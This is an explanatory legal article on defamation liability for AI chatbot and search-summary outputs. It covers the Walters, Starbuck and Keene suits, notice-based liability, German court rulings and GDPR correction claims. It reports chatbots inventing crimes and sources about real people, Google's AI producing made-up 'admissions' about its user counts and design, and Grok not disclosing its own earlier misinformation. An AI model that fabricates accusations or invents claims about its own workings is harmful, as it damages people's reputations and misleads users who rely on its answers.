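How much fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on how public a person she is. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning the developer didn't take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures have to show "actual malice", a standard the US Supreme Court set in 1964 in New York Times v. Sullivan. It means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. The plaintiff has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which is more than most civil claims require. Someone who joins a particular public debate can become a "limited-purpose" public figure, who needs to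 prove actual malice only for statements connected with that debate.

Velling is a private person, so she could win by proving negligence. But if the statement concerns a matter of public interest, a private person generally has to prove actual malice to receive punitive damages, or to receive compensation without evidence of harm.

A test about knowledge is awkward to apply to a language model, so courts look at what people knew. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware judge Adams (2026) explains that a plaintiff has to bring the state of mind "home" to the individuals responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, these might be the reporter and the editor, who read the sentence before it was published, but nobody at an AI company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. Unless someone deliberately built the model to lie, the company can hardly know that a particular answer is false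 until somebody complains.

### Why Section 230 may not protect developers

If a patient posted the accusation on X, Velling could sue the patient but probably not X. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection generally holds even if the service has ignored complaints that a post is false.

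However, Section 230 treats anyone responsible, even in part, for creating information as a provider of it. When a chatbot composes a sentence about Velling that appears on no web page, it is hard to identify another provider. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

Retrieval makes the question harder. If an AI Overview copied a false sentence word for word from a blog it linked to, Google could plausibly argue that the blogger had provided it. That argument is much weaker if the system turned a true notice about Nora Vellinger into a false one about Nora Velling. A deployer may also have a better defence than a developer, since it can say that the words came from another company's model.

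Google moved to dismiss the Delaware case on three grounds, none of which was Section 230, and assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output can be defamatory. If Section 230 doesn't apply to AI outputs, a complaint about an answer from Grok is legally important for X, even though X could safely ignore the same complaint about a user's post.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia who talks about gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT generated a summary in which Walters was accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl never published the claim.

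A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, giving several reasons, most of which could have decided the case alone.

The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. The evidence confirmed that OpenAI had warned its users about errors. The court also found that Riehl himself hadn't believed the accusation. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes the finding that he was "always skeptical" of it.

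On fault, the court decided that Walters was at least a limited-purpose public figure on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. According to Haynes Boone, the court also thought that OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce hallucinations together ruled out a finding of recklessness.

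Walters would also have lost under the easier standard, negligence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports his argument that releasing an error-prone chatbot was negligent. The court replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, under which a developer pays for every false statement however careful it has been. Georgia's defamation law instead requires negligence.

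Finally, there was no harm. Walters admitted that ChatGPT's statements hadn't hurt him, and Riehl was the only person who had received them.

Walters v. OpenAI is a poor guide to what would happen to Velling. The only reader of the claim about Walters disbelieved it and he suffered no harm, whereas Velling's patient believed the accusation and cancelled an appointment. The ruling on negligence matters more for later cases and is more debatable. The court was surely right that releasing an imperfect chatbot isn't negligent in itself, or nobody could release one. But a developer can be careless in narrower ways, for example by training a model to guess about private people when it could have trained the model to decline. Walters didn't rebut the testimony of OpenAI's expert, and a plaintiff who brought their own expert might do better.

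### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 for $15 million. Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the suit on July 24, 2026. A judge deciding such a motion has to accept the plaintiff's allegations as true, so most of what follows is Starbuck's account.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if prompted. On December 13 he posted about this on X and tagged Google's accounts, its chief executive and a senior scientist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again on February 22, 2024. Two days later the employee emailed to say that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck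 on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

The suit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products generated after those letters, between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include accusations that Starbuck committed rape and stalking, abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the products invented all of this and made up sources for it. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true.

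Google replied publicly that most of the claims concerned Bard hallucinations it had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That can't explain 22 statements from 2025. Starbuck's lawyers use Bard's statements as evidence of how long Google had known about the problem, but he isn't suing over them. Some press coverage, including Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026), also wrongly presents the suit as one about Bard.

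Google argued that Starbuck had failed to show publication. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, and that he hadn't named "a single person who was actually misled". Adams held that Starbuck didn't have to name anyone yet. Starbuck had described two people who approached him in 2025. One asked whether women had really accused him of assault, and the other believed that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Delaware law requires proof only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it.

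This part of Starbuck's case could still cause him trouble. He has dates for the 22 statements but hasn't identified who read them, and he may have prompted some of them himself. He also has two readers but hasn't said when they saw the claims, which may have been before his letters. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two would eventually have to be named and questioned. The judge left that for discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

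Google also relied on *Walters*, but Adams gave several reasons for not following it. The Georgia court had ruled after discovery, when it knew what Riehl had seen and thought. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the error, while Starbuck alleges that he told Google before any of the 22 statements appeared. He also alleges that Google deliberately built its AI to harm him, and Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects such a claim.

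Google's argument about its disclaimers failed because the disclaimers weren't in the record. Starbuck's complaint doesn't mention them, and Google didn't attach them. The judge couldn't tell what they said, how prominent they were, or whether people who looked up Starbuck had seen them, and she declined to accept Google's account of them. A disclaimer could still help Google later.

The judge hadn't seen Starbuck's letters either, so she didn't know which false statements they listed. She reasoned that they might have listed the same statements as the lawsuit, and might have reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who then did nothing. If so, the letters would be evidence of actual malice. Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not to the engineers who could have fixed the problem. She wasn't willing to assume that a legal department has no responsibility for policing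 what an AI product generates.

The ruling decides only that Starbuck's case may proceed. Delaware courts ask whether a plaintiff could possibly succeed, a lower standard than the plausibility federal courts require. The judge wrote that she conveyed "no agreement with the truth" of the allegations. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and the contents and timing of his letters will then matter a great deal. Five of the 22 statements came only two days after the second letter, when a careful company might still have been working on a fix. The claim about a shooting came 11 weeks after the first letter, which is harder to excuse, but that letter, sent in July, may not have mentioned a shooting.

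### A chatbot's "admissions"

Two of Starbuck's allegations come from statements that Google's own AI generated when questioned. One was that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users. The other was that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people the company's executives disagree with politically.

Neither the figure nor the confession is good evidence. A chatbot usually has no access to records of other people's conversations, and a model can invent a seven-digit number as easily as a false birthday. A model also normally has no special knowledge of why its developers built it as they did, and it can generate a confession for a user who seems to want one. A simple way to test the figure is to ask the same question 50 times; if the totals differ, the model is guessing.

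Google pointed out that Starbuck was contradicting himself by claiming that the AI constantly generates falsehoods about him but was accurate about its users and its own design. Adams let the AI's statements on both subjects count for now, because she thought it was at least possible that the AI tracks its users, understands its own design, and reported both correctly. She called the theory of deliberate engineering "sensational" but wouldn't reject it before discovery. Calvert (2026) notes that word in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, whose subtitle concerns what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker".

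Volokh thinks other parts of Starbuck's case could succeed, but he calls the AI's admissions "red herrings" in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He doesn't think an AI's statements about facts or law are evidence of what the facts or the law are. That seems right, and the ruling doesn't really contradict it, because the judge applied a very low threshold. The figure of 2.8 million is not a reliable count of the people who read the claims. Google's logs, if it kept them, could provide a real count, and Starbuck's lawyers can now ask for them.

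### Keene v. Google

While in prison for drug offences, James Keene helped the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer, a story Apple TV dramatised in the series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as a murderer. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), one overview stated that he was serving life without parole "according to Wikipedia", although his lawyers say the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Another attributed the murders of three women to him. The system most likely confused Keene with the man he had informed on.

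Keene says he first complained to Google on May 27, 2025, followed up four days later, and wrote again sometime after June 27. He alleges that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the case proceed. Keene counts as a limited-purpose public figure, so he too has to prove actual malice. Like the Delaware ruling, this one doesn't decide whether Google defamed anyone. But Keene's suit survived in federal court, where the threshold is higher, so it may be a better guide to other plaintiffs' chances than Starbuck's.

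On October 14 Keene filed an amended complaint with newer examples. It alleges that on June 15, 2026, an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina. It also alleges that other summaries called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in late September, and that another from September described a ten-year sentence for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons.

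These examples aren't equally strong. The claim about a life sentence is essentially the one Keene had reported more than a year earlier, so if he can prove that it reappeared, it bears directly on what Google did after he complained. The statements about drugs and guns are new, and they are closer to the truth because Keene did have a drug conviction, though he says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. American courts generally excuse small inaccuracies if the gist of a statement is true, and Google may argue that these statements qualify.

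If the alleged apology exists, it shows that someone at Google had read the complaint and accepted that the statement was false, so it would be hard for Google to argue afterwards that nobody there knew. But Google may have tried to fix the error and failed, and the public record doesn't yet show what its engineers did. Google hadn't answered the amended complaint by mid-October.

Unlike Starbuck's complaint, the amended complaint also names people who allegedly saw the same or similar results. Bot Mutiny points out that the amended complaint seeks at least $2.5 million on its first page and "$250.000.000" on a later page, with no explanation of the difference.

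| | Walters | Starbuck | Keene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | One, who didn't believe the claim | Two unnamed people, and others he hasn't identified | Several named people, he alleges |
| Earlier complaints | No evidence of any | Posts on X, then two letters the judge hadn't seen | From three days after the first false statement, he alleges |
| Disclaimers | Evidence confirmed that users got them | Not in the record | Disputed |
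| Harm | None, by his own admission | Emotional distress, he alleges | Still to be proved |
| Result | OpenAI won on the evidence | The case may proceed | Part of the case may proceed |

### How far disclaimers help

In the Keene case, Google argues that its disclaimers prevent AI Overviews from being defamatory. In January 2026 it told the court that ordinary users wouldn't believe the summaries conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). It pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". Judge Durkin found that the two sides disputed whether the notice had appeared, so he couldn't dismiss the case on that ground.

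It is odd for Google to argue that ordinary users don't take its AI summaries as factual, because the summaries would have little purpose if that were true. Google puts them above its search results because it wants people to use them, and in 2024 it told the public that they were about as accurate as its featured snippets.

Volokh's post *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk of Error*, whose title appears in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, makes the more general objection that people act on information they know might be wrong. If a neighbour told Velling's patients, "I'm not certain, but I think she lost her licence for fraud," many would look for another dentist just to be safe. The post also quotes a warning that "hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users come to trust a model that is usually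 right. On that view, a disclaimer that made sense in 2023 may protect readers less as models improve, since fewer of them will think it applies to the answer they are reading.

Disclaimers still have some value as evidence. In Walters, the warnings were consistent with everything else the court knew about Riehl, a sceptical journalist checking a document. They also showed that OpenAI hadn't hidden the general risk. But readers can't tell from a general warning which answer is false. If a company has received proof that its chatbot is wrong about Velling, it knows of a specific error that its disclaimer doesn't disclose.

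### Suits that settled or stalled

Several other cases haven't produced a ruling on whether a developer is liable, though they show how such disputes can end.

Starbuck sued Meta before he sued Google. He sought more than $5 million over false statements by Meta's AI that he took part in the January 6 riot. Meta told Fortune that it had already released updates to improve its models. In August 2025, it settled and hired Starbuck to advise it on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot. Few plaintiffs could expect such influence over the product that had defamed them, because someone without a large following would have much less to offer Meta.

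The riot claim also appears in four of the 22 statements in the Google suit, possibly because news stories about the Meta case had by then put Starbuck's name next to the riot on many web pages, as happened with Google's advice about glue. If so, suing over a false claim can help spread it.

In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* says that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court. This case could be the most useful one for ordinary firms, because a business that isn't a public figure would have to prove only negligence, and losses from cancelled contracts are easier to measure than damage to reputation.

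Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine merged him with a convicted man who had a similar name. Almost exactly the same thing could have happened to Velling, but Battle's case went to arbitration, a private process whose results other people can't rely on as precedent. Companies' terms of service often require arbitration. Velling hasn't agreed to any terms because she has never used the chatbot, but if she opens an account to check what it tells people about her, the developer's lawyers may argue that she has agreed to them.

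Sergii Grybniak, who raised about $600,000 by selling crypto tokens, filed the two newest suits that Volokh counted, against Google and X. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of failing to register the sale. A court found against him on registration but left the fraud claims for trial. He then settled without admitting anything and agreed to pay $100,000. He alleges that AI products from both companies stated to users that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud or deception, and continued to do so after he pointed out the mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that newspapers often face similar claims that their summaries of real documents overstate them.

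### Volokh's case for liability after notice

Volokh's main proposal, in *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*, is that once someone tells a company that its AI is generating a specific falsehood about them, the company should be liable if it doesn't act reasonably to stop it. He applied the idea to Starbuck's suit. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, if Google's executives and lawyers knew the statements were false and Google kept publishing them, that might be enough to show actual malice.

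The proposal would let a court find that a company knew about an error even though its staff don't read its product's answers. It also avoids the strict liability that worried the Georgia court, because the company wouldn't be liable to a public figure for an error that nobody had reported. A private person could still argue that the company had designed the product carelessly.

A letter telling an AI company that its chatbot has made a false statement would put the company in a worse position than a newspaper in one respect. A newspaper prints an article once, and courts mainly consider what its staff knew that day, so a letter that arrives a week later is usually not evidence that they knew the article was wrong. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so everything it generates after the letter arrives is a new publication by a company that has been told of the error.

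The first of three serious replies is that notices can be false. A dentist who did lose a licence for fraud, or a politician with a real scandal, has an incentive to tell the developer that the story is invented. A company that risks a lawsuit for leaving the statement up, and faces no penalty for removing it, will tend to remove it.

This is a real danger, but the duty is only to act reasonably, which can include checking. Many false claims about people are easy to check. If a chatbot cites a news article that doesn't exist, an employee can discover this in a minute, and the dental board can confirm that Velling has a licence. Grybniak's complaint is harder to check, because somebody has to read a judgment and a settlement to see what the court decided. Instead of repeating or deleting the claim, the company could have its product state that the SEC alleged fraud and that no court ruled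 on the allegation.

Another reply is that developers can't reliably stop a model from repeating a claim. Filters miss new wordings, and edits to a model can fail or damage other knowledge. A rule that punished every recurrence would therefore punish companies that had done their best. Volokh's version would require only a reasonable attempt, even if it sometimes fails.

How much a notice covers is a harder question. Suppose Starbuck's letters complained only about accusations of assault. Under a narrow reading, Google would not have had notice about the shooting, and a person about whom a chatbot invents a new crime each week would have to send a new letter after each one. Under a broad reading, any invented crime after the first letter counts against the company, which is close to strict liability for everyone who has ever complained. A sensible middle position would depend on what the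 letter described. If it showed that the product was inventing crimes about one person, blocking only the sentence in the letter would not be enough, because the company could reasonably have told the product to mention crimes by that person only when a retrieved source supports them.

The remaining objection to liability is that companies will block too much. After a German court held Google liable for an AI Overview, *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicted that answer engines would become cautious and stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. Small firms with common names could disappear from AI answers. This is mostly a prediction so far, but ChatGPT's filter on the names of Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and others shows that such blocking can happen.

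How much a missing answer matters depends on whom it is about. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a private dentist's disciplinary record, patients can still look it up on the board's website. Refusing to discuss accusations against a senator would be much worse, since voters need that information and the senator has more power to demand silence. The actual malice standard partly accounts for this difference by requiring public figures to prove more. In principle, courts could also treat an excessive block as unreasonable, but nobody is likely to sue a chatbot company for not mentioning them. Lawsuits therefore only push companies to block more, and Volokh's proposal would reduce that pressure but not remove it.

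### How a complaint becomes evidence

Suppose Velling writes to the developer on March 10, enclosing the patient's screenshot and a letter from the dental board confirming that her licence is valid. The developer's records of how it handled her complaint will then be some of the best evidence in any lawsuit.

If an employee checks the board's website that afternoon, blocks the accusation, tests other wordings and replies to Velling within a week, records of those steps will help the developer. If the accusation then reappears in May in response to a question nobody had anticipated, Velling could still argue that the developer built the product negligently, but she would have great difficulty proving that it didn't care whether the statement was true.

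If nobody replies and the accusation continues, Velling's lawyer can use the same letter to show that the developer had proof of the error on March 10, and can list every later answer that repeated it. Adams notes that courts have accepted a refusal to retract a false statement, or to acknowledge a known error, as circumstantial evidence of actual malice. Such evidence matters because employees rarely admit in writing that they knew a statement was false.

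Apologising without fixing the error may be the worst response for the developer. An apology like the one Keene describes shows that someone read the letter, which silence would leave in doubt. This isn't a reason for companies never to apologise, because the apology does damage mainly when the false statement returns and the company can't show that it tried to prevent this. Fixing the error carries little legal risk, since Rule 407 generally prevents a later repair from being used as proof of fault, but no similar rule excludes evidence that a company fixed nothing.

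The developer might also try to keep knowledge of errors from the people who could be blamed. Complaints could go to an inbox that nobody reads, or to lawyers who never tell the engineers. The requirement to prove that the responsible individuals acted with actual malice gives companies some reason to try this, but it is risky. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton, a 1989 newspaper case, the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, and the Delaware judge was unwilling to assume that Google's lawyers weren't responsible. A jury may also doubt that a company able to update its model every few weeks was unable to pass complaints to its engineers.

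Deleting the logs would also be risky, because a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve the relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for letting a routine 30-day deletion continue. The logs may also help the developer, for example by showing that only ten people received the accusation about Velling, or that most of the statements about Starbuck went to Starbuck himself.

Velling's complaint will be harder to dismiss if it quotes the false statement, gives the date and the question that produced it, encloses proof, describes any pattern she has noticed, and asks for a correction in writing. A post on X that tags the chief executive may get a quicker reply, as Starbuck's did, but a dated letter makes it much easier to prove what the company knew. She should also ask the patient to keep the original conversation and be willing to testify, because she has no case unless someone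 else read the statement.

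## Legal claims in Europe and Canada

A claimant in Germany can have a court stop an AI product's false statement without showing that anyone at the company was careless. American plaintiffs have to prove fault, so the same claimant might do better in Germany than in the United States. Individuals in Europe can also use data protection law, which covers more kinds of error but has been very slow so far. In Canada, a tribunal has made an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake, and a musician has brought a claim against Google.

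### The Munich judgment

In January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices, including luring customers into "subscription traps", demanding payment for bills they had already paid, and changing its name to avoid being traced. A search six days later gave a similar answer. The system had confused the publisher with other firms. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about one of those firms and didn't mention the publisher.

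The publisher and a subsidiary complained. The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes what happened next:

- On 2 February their lawyers sent Google a letter and an email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed them to an online form. The lawyers submitted the complaint again through the form.
- On 10 February, according to the publishers, a new search still produced much the same text.
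- On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google took 22 days to ask its first question about an accusation of fraud. At some point the overview changed, and the new version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. This is a better correction than a block, because people who half remember the accusation can learn that it was about someone else. But Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, and the court found that Google hadn't checked the overview against its sources even after the complaints.

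On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I issued an interim injunction, a fast order that applies until a full lawsuit settles the matter. The main question was whether the overview was Google's own statement. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had ruled in 2018 that a search engine is only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists and has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. Google wanted the same rule to apply to AI Overviews.

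The Munich judges refused and held that the overview was Google's own statement. The overview answered the question in its own words, sorted the supposed tricks under its own headings and ended with advice. Above all, it made claims that were in none of the linked pages, which did not connect the publishers with the other firms or mention frequent name changes.

The 2018 ruling had also relied on the practical concerns that a search engine can't investigate what strangers write on millions of pages, and that people couldn't use the internet without one. The Munich court thought neither concern applied, because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anybody, and people can still find things through ordinary links if there is no overview. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

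Checking every overview against its sources in advance would be expensive, but in this case an employee could have searched the law firm's article for the publisher's name and seen that it wasn't there.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside would correct the impression, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This overview carried no warning that it might be unreliable. A prominent warning might have made some difference, but the court said that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it.

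Finally, the publishers would have had nobody else to sue, because the law firm had never written about them. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some work to disprove. This argument is persuasive when the system invents the claim, but weaker when an overview accurately repeats a false blog post, because the victim can then sue the blogger.

### What the ruling leaves open

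The court did not decide whether Google is liable in Germany for every false overview from the moment it appears, as headlines about the case suggested, or only after a complaint. It didn't have to, because Google had received a complaint both by email and through its form. The classification points toward immediate liability, since German law lets people demand that someone stop making a false statement regardless of fault. But the court also wrote that one might consider requiring a check only after a complaint. That narrower rule would be close to Eugene Volokh's proposal for liability after notice, except that nobody would have to prove what Google's staff knew.

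The publishers also had less to prove than an American plaintiff would, because the speaker has to show that factual claims that seriously damage a reputation are true. Google cited angry customer reviews, but the court held that anonymous reviews don't establish that their contents are true, and that none of them described anyone subscribing unknowingly. The publishers had submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other firms.

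The judges treated the claim that the publisher was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly, but they ruled against it because it rested on the false connection. They also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. Developers may well contest that reasoning on appeal, because it could make lawful but harsh AI answers easier to suppress.

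The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One overview had linked them to a debt collection agency, but the court didn't think working with such an agency was damaging enough to make Google prove the link, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. They also asked the court to forbid the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts dishonestly. Neither overview said this, and although readers might have concluded it, a court generally can't forbid a conclusion that readers draw for themselves.

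### Why changing the text wasn't enough

By the time of the judgment, Google's overview no longer contained the disputed claims, and Google argued that the risk of repetition had passed. The court disagreed for two reasons. Google hadn't signed an undertaking, which in German practice is a contract to stop making the statement and to pay a penalty for each breach. Google itself also said that overviews vary, so nobody could rule out that the algorithms would generate the claims again.

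A developer in Germany therefore can't expect to end a dispute by quietly fixing the output, because the error could recur even after many tests without an error.

Signing an undertaking is risky for the same reason. German law reduces the risk somewhat, because a court can normally fine a company for breaching an injunction only if the company was at fault, even though a claimant doesn't need to prove fault to get the injunction. If Google had tested many wordings, monitored the results and still missed one, records of that work could help it avoid a fine. The developer's efforts therefore matter in Germany too, but at a later stage than in the United States.

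Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. If Google doesn't pay, the court can have its managers detained. The money goes to the state, not to the publishers. The order also applies outside Germany, because other EU countries recognise such judgments.

Google told reporters in June that it would appeal the German ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's statement, which repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", a defence the court had already rejected. There seems to be no appeal decision yet, and the injunction can be enforced in the meantime. Appeals in interim proceedings end at the regional appeal court, so the Federal Court of Justice could consider the question only in a full lawsuit.

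### Hamburg, Frankfurt and the other German cases

A Hamburg court had reached a similar result against xAI eight months earlier. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which, according to the reply, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact says it receives no public money, directly or indirectly.

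In its order, LG Hamburg (2025), the court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its account, even though an AI had written them. Users might even give the statements extra weight because Grok described its answers as fact-based. As in Munich, the maximum fine is €250,000 per breach.

xAI had a chance to respond and said nothing, so the court didn't have to deal with any counterarguments. That makes the order a weaker precedent than the Munich judgment, in which Google contested nearly everything. Grok's post was also still online when the court ruled, about seven weeks after it appeared. Deleting one public post is much easier than finding a claim in private conversations, so xAI could have fixed at least that part in a minute.

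When a journalist later asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, it correctly answered no and added that misinformation on the subject was circulating. heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that Grok didn't mention having spread the misinformation itself until the journalist asked. Someone who had believed the August post could easily have missed that Grok's answer was a correction.

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court refused a group of doctors an injunction over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The overview stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outwards, when in fact they loosen the ligaments that hold it in place. The court refused the injunction because the bullet points that followed described the procedure correctly. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* quotes the court's conclusion that the text was "ultimately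 not false" in context.

The doctors couldn't claim defamation because the overview described an operation, not them. They relied on competition law, which forbids dominant companies from unfairly obstructing other businesses. The court thought it "entirely possible" for a false overview to do this, especially on a medical subject. But not every inaccuracy is an unreasonable obstruction, and the doctors didn't show that this one was.

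Reports disagree about whether the Frankfurt judges saw the overview as Google's own statement. PPC Land says they rejected Google's argument that the overview was merely third-party information, while heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* says they left the question open. The application failed either way, so the ruling is at most a hint of how a court might treat a clearly false overview.

A Berlin court reached a different conclusion about Google's AI summaries on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the court saw them as a new way of showing content from other websites. But that case was about trademarks and unfair competition, not a false accusation, so a later court could follow both rulings. It could treat a summary as an ordinary search result under trademark law and still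 treat it as Google's own statement when it falsely alleges fraud.

The case that could be the first to reach the Federal Court of Justice concerns a deployer, the cosmetic medicine company Aesthetify, which had a chatbot for patients on its website. In April 2025 a user asked the chatbot whether "Rick and Nick", the company's managing directors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A court document published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW states that the website itself had never described them as specialists. The association sued over the chatbot's false answers, and in May 2026 the appeal court in Hamm held the company responsible under unfair competition law, as Vetrugno describes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The ruling isn't final, and the court has allowed an appeal, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v.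 Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

This route is useful because a consumer association can act for readers who were misled, even if the false statement is flattering and harms nobody's reputation. Vetrugno sees all these cases except Berlin's as part of a trend towards holding companies accountable for what their systems generate. Vetrugno is probably right about the direction, but the Frankfurt claim failed, the Hamburg court heard only one side, and the Munich and Hamm rulings may be overturned on appeal.

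### The right to accurate data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects only individuals, so Velling could use it but the publishers couldn't. A company that owned her practice couldn't use it either.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, considering what it uses the data for. Under Article 16, the right to rectification, people can demand that a company correct false data about them. The company normally has a month to respond, and can extend this by two months for complicated requests.

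The right to correction covers errors that defamation law does not cover. If Velling asked the chatbot about herself and got the wrong birthday, she would have no defamation claim, but she could still ask for a correction.

In April 2024, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block answers to prompts that included the person's name, but only by blocking all information about them. OpenAI has used that kind of filter for other people, such as Brian Hood.

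noyb's second case, in March 2025, was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of that had happened, but ChatGPT had his home town and the number and sex of his children right. Those true details would make the story more believable to a neighbour.

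By the time noyb complained to the Norwegian authority, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. But noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. It also objected to OpenAI's reliance on a disclaimer. A task force of European data protection authorities had concluded in May 2024 that telling users about possible errors isn't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

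Neither complaint seems to have led to a published decision yet. The Austrian authority passed the first one to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, because the authority in a company's home country normally takes the lead. The Irish authority received it in September 2024 and said in March 2025 that it was still handling it. noyb directed the Norwegian complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office doesn't make the decisions about the model.

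### Does blocking an output correct the data?

Whether filtering out a false claim is legally sufficient depends partly on where the inaccurate data is. The GDPR counts storage as processing, and noyb essentially argues that if a model's weights contain the false claim, a filter only hides it while the company continues to store inaccurate data.

If the model contains no personal data, only its output can be inaccurate, and preventing that output might be enough. Hamburg's data protection authority took roughly this view in a 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to the product's inputs and outputs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious. It said that whether a model contains personal data has to be decided case by case, and depends largely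 on how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

Neither view works well for every error. If the chatbot had learned from an old document that Velling lost her licence, the model would contain a false claim to correct, and a filter would not remove it. If the chatbot was only guessing, there would be no false claim about her to delete, and the developer would have to stop the guessing. Tests that identify the cause of an error are therefore also relevant to whether a remedy is legally adequate.

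A developer may argue that it can't safely edit one fact in a large model. This is a real difficulty, and the law requires only reasonable steps. Italy's authority seems to have recognised this in 2023, when it told OpenAI to let people request the correction of false data that ChatGPT generated about them, or its erasure if correction wasn't technically feasible. But being unable to edit the weights doesn't settle the matter when the company could supply the correct fact in the prompt or retrieve an official record. Blocking a person's whole name for years looks especially hard to defend.

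For most people in Velling's position, a tested block on the false claim would solve most of the practical problem. noyb's objection matters more when the model is available without the block, such as through an API or as a download. Until a regulator decides one of these cases, a developer would be wise to start with the block, add the correct information where it can, and record why it couldn't do more.

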